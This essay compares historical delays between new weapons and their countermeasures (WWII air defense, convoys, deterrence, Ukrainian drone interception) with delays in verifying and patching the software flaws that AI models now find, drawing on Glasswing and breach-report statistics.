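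By 1938 Britain was operating coastal radar stations with a range of about 100 miles. A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers that distance in 24 minutes, and in early tests the information was out of date by the time it reached the pilots. The Royal Air Force therefore built a telephone network that combined reports from radar stations and human observers into one picture of the sky, which controllers used to direct the fighters. Germany also had working radar by 1939, so Britain's lead came from the network, which was ready when the Battle of Britain began in the summer of 1940.

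The German air force then switched to bombing at night, when British pilots needed radar in their own aircraft to find the bombers. The scientist Henry Tizard had raised this problem in a 1936 memo. Early sets flew in July 1940, but squadrons didn't have many good ones until early 1941, months after the heavy night raids began. The raids ended that May. Airborne radar arguably helped end them, though Germany was also moving aircraft east to attack the Soviet Union.

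### The flying bomb

Germany's V-1 was a pilotless jet aircraft with an 850-kilogram warhead. It first flew from a ramp in December 1942, but mass production began only in the spring of 1944, and the first bombs reached England on June 13.

The British used the delay to prepare. Roderic Hill, the defending commander, describes the preparations in his Gazette report, *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948). In early December 1943, he received orders to plan a defense. He submitted an outline within weeks and sent a revised plan to the units concerned on March 4. According to his report, when the main attack began in mid-June, crews put almost all the planned guns and balloons in place within five days of the order.

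The defense still worked badly at first. Planners had expected the V-1s to fly at about 6,000 feet, but they came in at 2,000 to 3,000. That was too high for light guns, and crews aiming heavy guns by hand couldn't follow the bombs quickly enough. Fighters did better, but only the fastest could catch a V-1, and they had about five minutes between the coast and the gun belt south of London. Mechanics stripped armor and paint from the fighters to make them faster. In the first five weeks the bombs killed about 3,000 people.

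Three inventions were expected to make the guns more effective. A new American radar, the SCR-584, tracked the target, and an improved predictor calculated where to aim. A proximity fuze, a small radio device in the shell, set off the explosive when the shell came near the bomb. Hill had been waiting for the radar and predictors since February, but they began arriving only in late June, and crews then had to train on them while the attack continued. The fuzes were too dangerous to fire over inhabited land, so they were of little use while the guns stood inland.

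On July 13 one of Hill's staff officers proposed moving all the guns to the coast, where the radar would also work better. Builders were already fixing the guns in permanent positions inland, and Hill thought consulting higher authorities would take too long, so he began the move that evening without their approval. The operation moved 23,000 men and women, and within four days all the heavy guns were in action on the coast. The Air Staff reprimanded Hill and made clear that he would take the blame if the move failed.

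At first it seemed to have failed. In the following six days, 204 of the 473 bombs that came within range reached London, a worse result than in the last week before the move. In the second week only slightly more than a quarter got through, and on August 28 the defenders brought down 90 of 97 and only four reached the city. *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to Britain's official history, gives totals for each phase, from which these shares follow:

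| Period | Bombs observed | Shot down by fighters | Shot down by guns | Brought down by all defenses | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to July 15, 1944 | 2,934 | 32% | 9% | 42% | 43% |
| July 16 to September 5, 1944 | 3,791 | 22% | 32% | 59% | 28% |
| September 16, 1944, to January 14, 1945 | 638 | 11% | 52% | 63% | 10% |
| March 3 to 29, 1945 | 125 | 3% | 70% | 73% | 10% |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from moving the guns, because new equipment and crew training took effect in the same weeks. Allied troops captured the French launching sites at the start of September, which ended the main attack just as the defense had become very effective.

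German crews also avoided the guns by launching V-1s from aircraft over the North Sea. On Christmas Eve 1944 they aimed at Manchester, far from the defended coast, and all 30 bombs that came within range crossed the shoreline. Only one reached the city, but the bombs killed 37 people. Hill thought more raids from unexpected directions would have had some success, because there weren't enough guns for the whole coast.

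### The rocket

The V-2 rocket, which first hit London on September 8, 1944, flew faster than sound, and no gun or aircraft could stop it. At best, radar could have given people a minute or two of warning, with many false alarms, so the government decided not to issue warnings. More than a thousand rockets fell on Britain over the next six and a half months and killed about 2,750 people.

Britain had plenty of warning about Germany's long-range rocket. The first hint came soon after war broke out in 1939, and agents reported test launches in late 1942. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the official history, explains that German engineers also needed the time, because they first had to stop the rockets from bursting before impact.

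Much of the British effort went into searching for enormous launchers, because experts imagined a rocket of 70 or 80 tons. The real one weighed less than 14 tons and took off from a slab of concrete. On September 4, four days before the first rocket landed, the military chiefs believed the threat to London had ended because Allied troops were overrunning northern France. Hill's intelligence officers pointed out that rockets could still reach the city from the Netherlands. Pilots then flew about 1,000 sorties in ten days against suspected launching areas, but a launching crew needed little equipment and could hide in the woods.

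### Submarines and convoys

A German submarine first sank a merchant ship in October 1914, and in February 1917 Germany began sinking ships around Britain without warning. That April the Allies and neutral countries lost more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The best countermeasure was the convoy, a centuries-old practice in which warships escort merchant ships in groups. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, thought it had too few escorts, but its estimate relied on a count of port traffic that included every small coastal vessel. Only about 20 of the ships arriving each day were ocean-going. A trial convoy sailed from Gibraltar in May 1917, and the system was in wide use by the autumn.

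Convoys worked mainly by making ships harder to find. If a submarine's crew can see a ship 10 miles away, a lone ship is visible from a strip 20 miles wide along its route, and the strips for 40 lone ships total 800 miles in width. If the same ships sail in a group two miles across, the strip is 22 miles wide, so the crew has about one thirty-sixth as many chances to spot them. A submarine that does find the convoy can usually sink only a few ships before it has to reload or escape.

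In the Second World War, Britain started convoys within days of the war's outbreak. Germany adapted from autumn 1940 by sending groups of submarines to attack at night on the surface, where the escorts' underwater sound detectors worked poorly. The escorts began receiving radar that could detect surfaced submarines in 1941, but for two years too few long-range aircraft patrolled the middle of the Atlantic, partly because commanders wanted them for bombing Germany. The defenders gained the advantage in May 1943, when Germany lost about 40 submarines in a month and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic.

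The United States entered the war knowing that convoys protected ships. When submarines began attacking off its east coast in January 1942, the navy still took until May to organize coastal convoys, though it was not waiting for any new invention. Hundreds of ships were lost in American waters that year.

### Deterrence in place of defense

On one day in August 1944, only four of 97 flying bombs reached London, a great success for the defense. But those four would have destroyed much of the city if they had carried nuclear warheads. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and more than eighty years later no country can stop a large nuclear attack.

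Deterrence took the place of defense. A country that can't block an attack may still prevent it by making sure the attacker would suffer for it. Let G be what the attacker expects to gain, L what it would lose to retaliation, and q the probability that retaliation follows. A calculating attacker holds back if:

qL > G

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but took longer to build a force that could reliably reach the United States. To keep q high, each side had to make sure enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. One way was to put missiles on submarines, as the United States began doing in 1960.

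Under deterrence, a partial defense can make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless if the other country strikes first with all its warheads. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the enemy's warheads, only 50 remain for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all. L falls to zero, and both sides have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 limiting defenses against long-range missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

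Deterrence doesn't need a technical answer to the weapon, so it could be a fallback if AI produces attacks that nobody can block, but only against an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose. If investigators would trace an engineered virus to its makers only one time in twenty, the chance of punishment is at most 5%, and the threatened loss must be more than 20 times the gain to deter them. For someone who expects to die in the attack, that loss may be close to zero.

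### Drones over Ukraine

Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022. These slow propeller aircraft carry explosives hundreds of miles. Ukraine could shoot them down with missiles, but the missiles cost far more than the drones, so Ukraine built a cheaper layer of defense, first with mobile machine-gun teams and later with small interceptor drones.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors had proved effective in combat by 2025 but became numerous only in 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russian launches then declined noticeably. Reaching this point took about three and a half years from the first Shahed attacks.

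Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of all drones. The faster drones can cut a mobile team's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. They can't evade Ukraine's missile defenses, but Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that they threaten the cheap layer that makes the whole defense affordable.

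The change shouldn't have been a surprise. Iran had shown a jet-powered Shahed in 2023, and Russia had used a few in 2025. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the mass attacks.

By early September 2026, several Ukrainian companies were working on faster interceptors, according to *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026). Tests went well, but a military spokesperson quoted in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) said that producing enough of them would be harder. Later that month, one new model had made its first kills and was moving toward mass production. Interception rates were rising in October, although *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, 2026) warned that the disruptions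 could undo some of the gains.

The newest figures come from *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch 2026, published December 3). Ukraine stopped 50 to 60 percent of jet-powered drones at the start of the summer, and its General Staff now reports stopping 77.4 percent. At July's rate of 1,500 launches a month, that improvement would reduce the number getting through from between 600 and 750 to about 340. But in June, when Russia launched only 350, at most 175 would have gotten through even at the earlier interception rate. More drones can therefore get through even when Ukraine intercepts a larger share.

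This cycle has taken about six months so far, compared with three and a half years for the first. That difference overstates how much the defenders have sped up, because they began the second cycle with factories, trained crews and a warning network. The second cycle is also more than a year long if counted from Russia's first jet-powered attacks in 2025. Nearer the front, both sides learned to jam the radio links of small drones, and in 2024 Russia began using drones that are controlled through a trailing optical fiber, which jamming doesn't affect.

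### What made a response quick

| Attack and first use | First working countermeasure | Wide deployment | What set the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, April 1915 | Cotton pads, May 1915 | Hoods, summer 1915; box respirators, from late 1916 | Making and improving millions of masks |
| Phosgene against the British, December 1915 | P helmet, July 1915 | Before the attack | Defense came first |
| Mustard gas, July 1917 | Box respirator, for eyes and lungs only | No full protection by 1918 | Covering the whole body |
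| Mass daylight bombing of Britain, summer 1940 | Radar experiment, February 1935 | 1938 to 1940 | Building the network, which was ready in time |
| Mass night bombing of Britain, September 1940 | Airborne radar, July 1940 | Early 1941 | Producing better sets and aircraft |
| V-1, June 1944 | Fast fighters, June 1944 | Radar-directed coastal guns, July to August 1944 | Late equipment, training and gun positions |
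| V-2, September 1944 | None | None | No means of interception |
| Submarines against merchant ships, October 1914 | Modern trial convoy, May 1917 | Autumn 1917 | The Admiralty's reluctance |
| Submarine groups at night, autumn 1940 | Escort radar, 1941 | Spring 1943 | Too few escorts and long-range aircraft |
| Nuclear weapons, August 1945 | No adequate defense | Deterrence, from 1949 | No means of stopping nearly every weapon |
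| Shahed drones, September 2022 | Guns and missiles, 2022; interceptor drones, by 2025 | Interceptors, spring 2026 | Finding a cheap defense and producing it |
| Jet-powered drones, 2025; mass use, June 2026 | Missiles and aircraft at once; faster interceptors, September 2026 | Still under way in December 2026 | Late start and mass production |

Lags were shortest where a commander could impose the defense. British officers didn't have to persuade each soldier to wear a mask, and Hill moved an entire gun belt in four days. But central control also let the Admiralty withhold convoys from everyone. Hill was quick partly because he was willing to act without permission, and few hospital managers or mayors could do the same.

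Warning helped when defenders understood the threat and had a defense they could build. Britain met both conditions against the daylight bomber. It knew that the V-1 was coming but misjudged how high it would fly, and it heard about the V-2 years ahead but found no way to intercept it. Ukraine knew that jet-powered drones existed but didn't prepare in time.

Existing production mattered at least as much. Radar and proximity fuzes were already under development for use against piloted aircraft, so the Allies could turn them against the V-1 within weeks. If engineers had started work on them when the first flying bomb landed, the campaign would have ended before they finished. A stock of equipment that works against many threats can therefore shorten the delay in defending against a new one.

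Attackers gained most by changing the conditions a defense depended on. Mustard gas attacked the skin instead of the lungs, submarines surfaced to avoid the sound detectors, and the jet-powered drones left machine-gun crews too little time to aim. Attackers also needed time to find these changes, more than two years for mustard gas. If AI shortens that search, a defense might lose its value before it is fully deployed.

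The lack of an invention explains only some of the delays. Faster research might have produced a cheap interceptor drone sooner, and perhaps a defense against the V-2. It wouldn't have persuaded the Admiralty to try convoys or brought trained crews to the coast. In the exposure-window formula, much of the delay falls under deployment, which faster research alone does little to shorten.

### How much these cases can prove

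The lags in the table are less exact than they look, because they depend on what counts as a countermeasure and when the count starts. The lag for chlorine is eleven days if a damp pad counts, but about a year and a half if only the box respirator does. The lag for submarines is more than two and a half years from the first sinking, but about three months from the start of the 1917 campaign.

Historians who try to classify whole periods have a similar problem. The political scientist Jack Levy, reviewing the literature in 1984, found that scholars defined the offense-defense balance differently and often disagreed about which side had the advantage. The V-1 shows how the answer can depend on the measure. By late August 1944 the defenders were clearly winning in terms of the share of flying bombs shot down, but the attackers did well in terms of cost. The warheads on the roughly 10,500 flying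 bombs launched at Britain weighed about 9,000 tons, while Allied aircraft dropped more than 120,000 tons of bombs on targets connected with the V-weapons. Hill found no sign that attacks on the later V-1 launching sites reduced the rate of fire.

Technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive too. Railroads can carry an invading army to the border, but they can also carry reserves to stop it. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but that beliefs about which it favors have little effect on the likelihood of war.

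The concept has nevertheless remained popular. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) suggests this may be partly because the number of great powers, another common explanation for war, changes too rarely to explain much. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, defends the approach but calls it a collection of hypotheses, not strictly a theory. Blagden, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), reconsiders whether a meaningful balance exists and notes that the idea still shapes debates about East Asia and computer attacks.

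Lieber's finding is only a limited objection here, because it concerns whether states go to war, while the question about AI is how long people remain exposed once an attack is possible. Levy's criticism still applies, because anyone who measures a lag has to choose when it starts and ends.

These cases are also a biased sample of military inventions, because they became famous for a frightening weapon or a dramatic response. The sample omits weapons that failed before anyone needed a defense, which makes attackers look stronger, but it also omits many defenses that arrived too late to help people who left no records, which makes defenders look stronger. Tabarrok's long record of war deaths has the same problem.

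The surviving accounts also come from people whose defenses held. Hill judged the move to the coast a success, and the figures are consistent with that, but a commander whose gamble had failed would have written a different report. Evidence about nuclear deterrence has the same problem on a larger scale. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would still have been about 46 percent, so the absence of nuclear war doesn't show that the risk was small.

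Finally, nearly all the attackers and defenders in these cases were states. They had armies, factories and territory, and most could survive months without a good defense against a new weapon. London endured five weeks of poor defense against the V-1 because each bomb destroyed only a few houses. A contagious pathogen might do most of its damage in that time, and its makers might have no launch sites for an army to capture.

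## From finding software flaws to fixing them

Wartime countermeasures often had to wait for factories, trained crews or a commander's consent. A software patch needs no factory and costs almost nothing to copy, so software should be one of the easiest fields for defenders to keep up in. It is also where AI has most visibly sped up discovery. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, the share of flaws that language models found rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

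In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had already found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch the flaws.

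### The path of a flaw

A model examining code first produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected flaw. Somebody then has to verify it by reproducing the problem, judging its severity and checking whether a fix already exists. If the flaw is real, the finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write, test and release a patch. The finder then publishes the details, often under an identifier in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

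Under coordinated disclosure, finders conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner. The wait after the patch gives users time to install it. The 90-day limit pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore the report, but if it expires before they have a patch, attackers learn about a flaw that nobody can yet fix.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

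Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 its model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws, according to Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

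Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2 on the same dashboard, from which the shares follow:

| Stage | Findings | Lost or still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 83% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 6% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 69% of those confirmed |
| Reported with or without review | 5,087 | 87% of candidates |
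| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 29% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 88% of those reported |

All these counts come from Anthropic, although the outside firms decided which findings were real. The reports went to 680 projects. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Overall, 1.7 percent of the candidates had led to a patch, up from 0.4 percent in May.

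The model's mistakes account for little of the drop. Only 6 percent of the reviewed findings were wrong, and nobody had reviewed 83 percent of the candidates. The 69 percent is harder to interpret. Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report every confirmed flaw, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

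Patching fell further behind between May 22 and November 2. Maintainers patched 532 more flaws, or about 23 a week, but received about 150 new reports a week. The backlog of unpatched reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports, though some reports will need no patch.

In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most reports were still recent. By November, the first 1,596 were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 of them still had no patch. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms or duplicates, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without review.

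### A dispute over the count

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, interprets the figures much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, up 15 since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in that time. It also finds about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and doubts that 94.2 percent of the reviewed findings can be real.

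In *Glasswing*, Patrick Cornelißen (2026) compares VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and points out that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck has itself traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck ends its post by advertising its own products, which may explain how it presents its numbers but doesn't make them wrong. The others in this dispute also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells security tools and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service.

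In its ledger, Anthropic uses the label "duplicate" when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw, and "withdrawn" for flaws that were already known. The duplicates therefore don't show, as VulnCheck takes them to, that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. They do weaken the headline figure of 37,966 candidates, because they make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the other candidates include the same share of duplicates, the total would be fewer than 30,000 separate problems.

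The complaint about severity is stronger. Cornelißen cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The outside firms' downgrades in May also support the complaint. Inflated ratings waste time because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, said in May that he had spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos that amounted to one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. It confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

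Those reports were outside the reviewed group, so they don't contradict the 94.2 percent. But they fit poorly with a test of an early version of the scanner, described in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged only one invalid. Eleven more were genuine but duplicated other reports. Curl's code has already had unusually close scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that testers check whether the program misbehaves as described, while maintainers also consider whether anyone could exploit the behavior in normal use. Anthropic concedes that its reports can misjudge a project's security assumptions.

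VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws it traced. That is weak evidence that the rest are harmless, since private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them.

### Organizations that repair their own code

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model. Companies patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. That is about 100 a day, compared with roughly three a day for the open-source flaws between May and November.

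Both results come from Anthropic, whose update doesn't give the number of companies using Claude Security or the severity of the flaws they fixed. The daily rates therefore don't fairly measure how much faster companies fix flaws than open-source projects do. Anthropic's explanation is still plausible. A company that scans its own code can send a finding straight to the engineer who wrote the code and is paid to deal with it. An open-source report usually goes to a volunteer, who must interpret a stranger's description and has no obligation to answer.

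Anthropic has also repaired its own systems on a large scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), although an internal "issue" may be a smaller problem than a flaw in a widely used program.

Outsiders' reports can also lead to quick fixes if the project has enough people. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to look for flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They sent 59 reports, and the developers accepted 38 fixes, or 64 percent. Linux is open source, but many companies pay engineers to work on it.

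### Why volunteers are the bottleneck

Most open-source projects have no such staff. Ulises Gascón, who helps run security work at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, writes in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in open source. The foundation's security team stopped work from September 17 to October 6 so people could rest, after curl took a summer break. The foundation still published 34 CVE records that September, its highest monthly total so far.

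Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had finished patching, so the typical wait is longer.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, needs 30 to 60 minutes to understand one report, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). At that rate, understanding the 5,087 Glasswing reports would take between 2,500 and 5,100 hours, not counting the time to fix the flaws. Anthropic is also only one of many senders. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

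Faster discovery also makes waiting more dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so finders can no longer expect it to stay secret for 90 days. The company will therefore publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, starting with flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. It will also shorten the wait after a patch from 45 days to 30. Maintainers of projects with serious flaws already past the old limit get 30 more days before publication.

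A shorter deadline may move a flaw up a maintainer's list, but it doesn't give the maintainer more hours to work on fixes. Glasswing has sent an average of about seven reports to each project. If a lone maintainer receives seven serious reports at once and takes two weeks to fix each flaw, six patches will be ready within 90 days but only two within 30. Under a 30-day deadline, the other five flaws would become public without a fix.

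To avoid this outcome, Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. Flaws in critical infrastructure or shared technical standards can get a separate schedule. But holding reports back to suit maintainers leaves the flaws in place for others to find, and attackers can look for them at any pace they choose.

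### Attempts to relieve maintainers

One remedy is to send a patch with the report. Anthropic includes a draft patch where it can, labels it as AI-written, and offers to help the maintainer finish it. The maintainer still has to check that the patch removes the flaw without breaking something else, because some AI repairs in the tests described earlier introduced new problems.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft have tried doing more of the checking before sending reports to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's staff removed duplicates. Seven researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days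 on each project.

商傳媒 reports that maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws by November 15, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of Netty, a participating networking project, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

Funding can give maintainers some of that time. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and cloud companies to help maintainers sort and fix the incoming reports, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* says the company's fund for open-source security gives each project $10,000 over a year, which helps a volunteer but is far less than a salary. Anthropic's contribution in August was larger, at $35 million, but The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its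 strongest model finds* (2026) describes it as credits for using AI. These can help maintainers scan code and draft patches, but they don't provide an income.

Anthropic's models had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws by the time it launched OSS Scanner in October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that sign up for the scanner get its findings immediately, without human review or a fixed publication deadline. Some can use them well. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, as saying that early AI reports were "appalling" but that Anthropic's are now as good as people's and sometimes better. Arapov finds reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer can verify them right away.

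The service gets around the shortage of reviewers by having maintainers do the reviewing. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Overloaded projects, which presumably have most of the unpatched flaws, gain little from it.

### Is fixing slow by nature or by organization?

If repairs were slow mainly because they are difficult, similar programs of AI-assisted reporting should have similar results. The results so far differ widely:

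| Source of the reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-source projects | 5,087 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | 99 | 56% |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 | 64% |
| Cornelißen's scanning service | 120 | 80% |

These figures also come from the organizations that sent the reports, and the comparison is rough. The smaller programs chose their reports more carefully, and the reports had been pending for different lengths of time. "Fixed" also doesn't always mean the same thing. Anthropic says its figure counts released fixes, and by that standard the pilot's share falls from 56 percent to 14 percent, only slightly higher than Anthropic's.

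Even so, much of the delay before a fix looks organizational. Reports get fixed more often when someone has checked them first, when a project receives only a few, or when it has paid staff. The companies involved could easily pay for the checking. If all seven researchers in the pilot worked full time on a project for two days, checking reports for Glasswing's 680 projects at that rate would take about 9,500 working days, or some 40 people for a year. Finding people who know each program well enough to change it safely is harder, because that knowledge takes time to acquire and only one or two volunteers may have it.

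Some of the delay is inherent in the work. When the flaw is in a technical standard, every organization that uses the standard has to agree on the change, and one project can't agree on behalf of the others, no matter how many staff it has. Fixes for power plants and similar systems are also hard to deploy, even if someone writes them quickly.

This problem is milder for ordinary flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a maintainer needs one hour to read a report, four to write the patch and three to review and test it. If AI writes the patch almost instantly, the total falls from eight hours to four. Repair becomes twice as fast, but Glasswing's partners say discovery has become more than ten times as fast. To keep up with ten times as many flaws, maintainers would then have to work five times as many hours, unless they came to trust AI with the reading and testing as well.

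## From published flaw to installed fix

Once a maintainer releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack users who haven't installed it. The harm depends on how long users take to install the patch and how long attackers take to exploit the flaw.

### How long defenders take

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known figures on the defenders' side. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses anonymized records from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The records cover more than 31,000 security incidents. Verizon counts more than 22,000 of these as breaches because somebody obtained data without permission. A separate set of records shows how 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure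 Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Measure | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Known exploited flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Known exploited flaws the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

The 20 percent figure comes from runZero, a security company, and the last row comes from CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. Software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in, ahead of stolen passwords, which account for 13 percent.

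AI probably didn't cause the decline in patching. The data end in fall 2025, before the surge in AI bug-finding, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws.

The 43-day median measures the time to a full fix, not the time it takes to patch half of all machines. A full fix presumably means that an organization has repaired every affected machine, so one unpatched server is enough to delay it. Since organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws, the median presumably leaves out those that are still open.

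Qualys, a security company that supplied patching records to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of nine days between detection and closure, the same as a year earlier. But 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent, and 9 percent had no prospect of being closed soon.

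Abbasi's explanation is that defenders worked as hard as ever while the load grew. Cases rose 78 percent in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Multiplying these totals by the 28-day percentages gives about 216 million cases closed within four weeks in the first year and 343 million in the second, or 59 percent more. Some of the growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines, but that wouldn't explain why a larger share stayed open.

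Tenable, another contributor to Verizon's data, reported worse results than Qualys. In its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched in nearly every product category. One possible reason is that browsers and operating systems, which often update themselves, make up a large share of Qualys's cases but only a few of Tenable's categories. Both companies sell products for managing flaws, so both benefit when the problem looks severe.

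### How long attackers take

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws disclosed or exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports its main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

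Attackers were exploiting an average of 11 zero-days (flaws they use before the software's maker knows of them) a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. These averages imply that zero-days made up about 88 of the 141 exploited flaws in 2026 and 96 of the 127 in 2025. Attackers therefore went from exploiting roughly 2.6 already-public flaws a month to 6.6, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. The researchers think AI may be helping attackers study patches and announcements, but they don't claim to have shown it.

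Other measurements suggest that zero-days make up a growing share of exploited flaws. IT Brief New Zealand reports figures from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack. On average, that attack came 21.5 days after disclosure in 2025, but eight hours before disclosure by July 23, 2026. Zero-days made up more than 80 percent of the exploited flaws. In Google's data, however, the zero-day share fell from about 76 percent to 62 percent.

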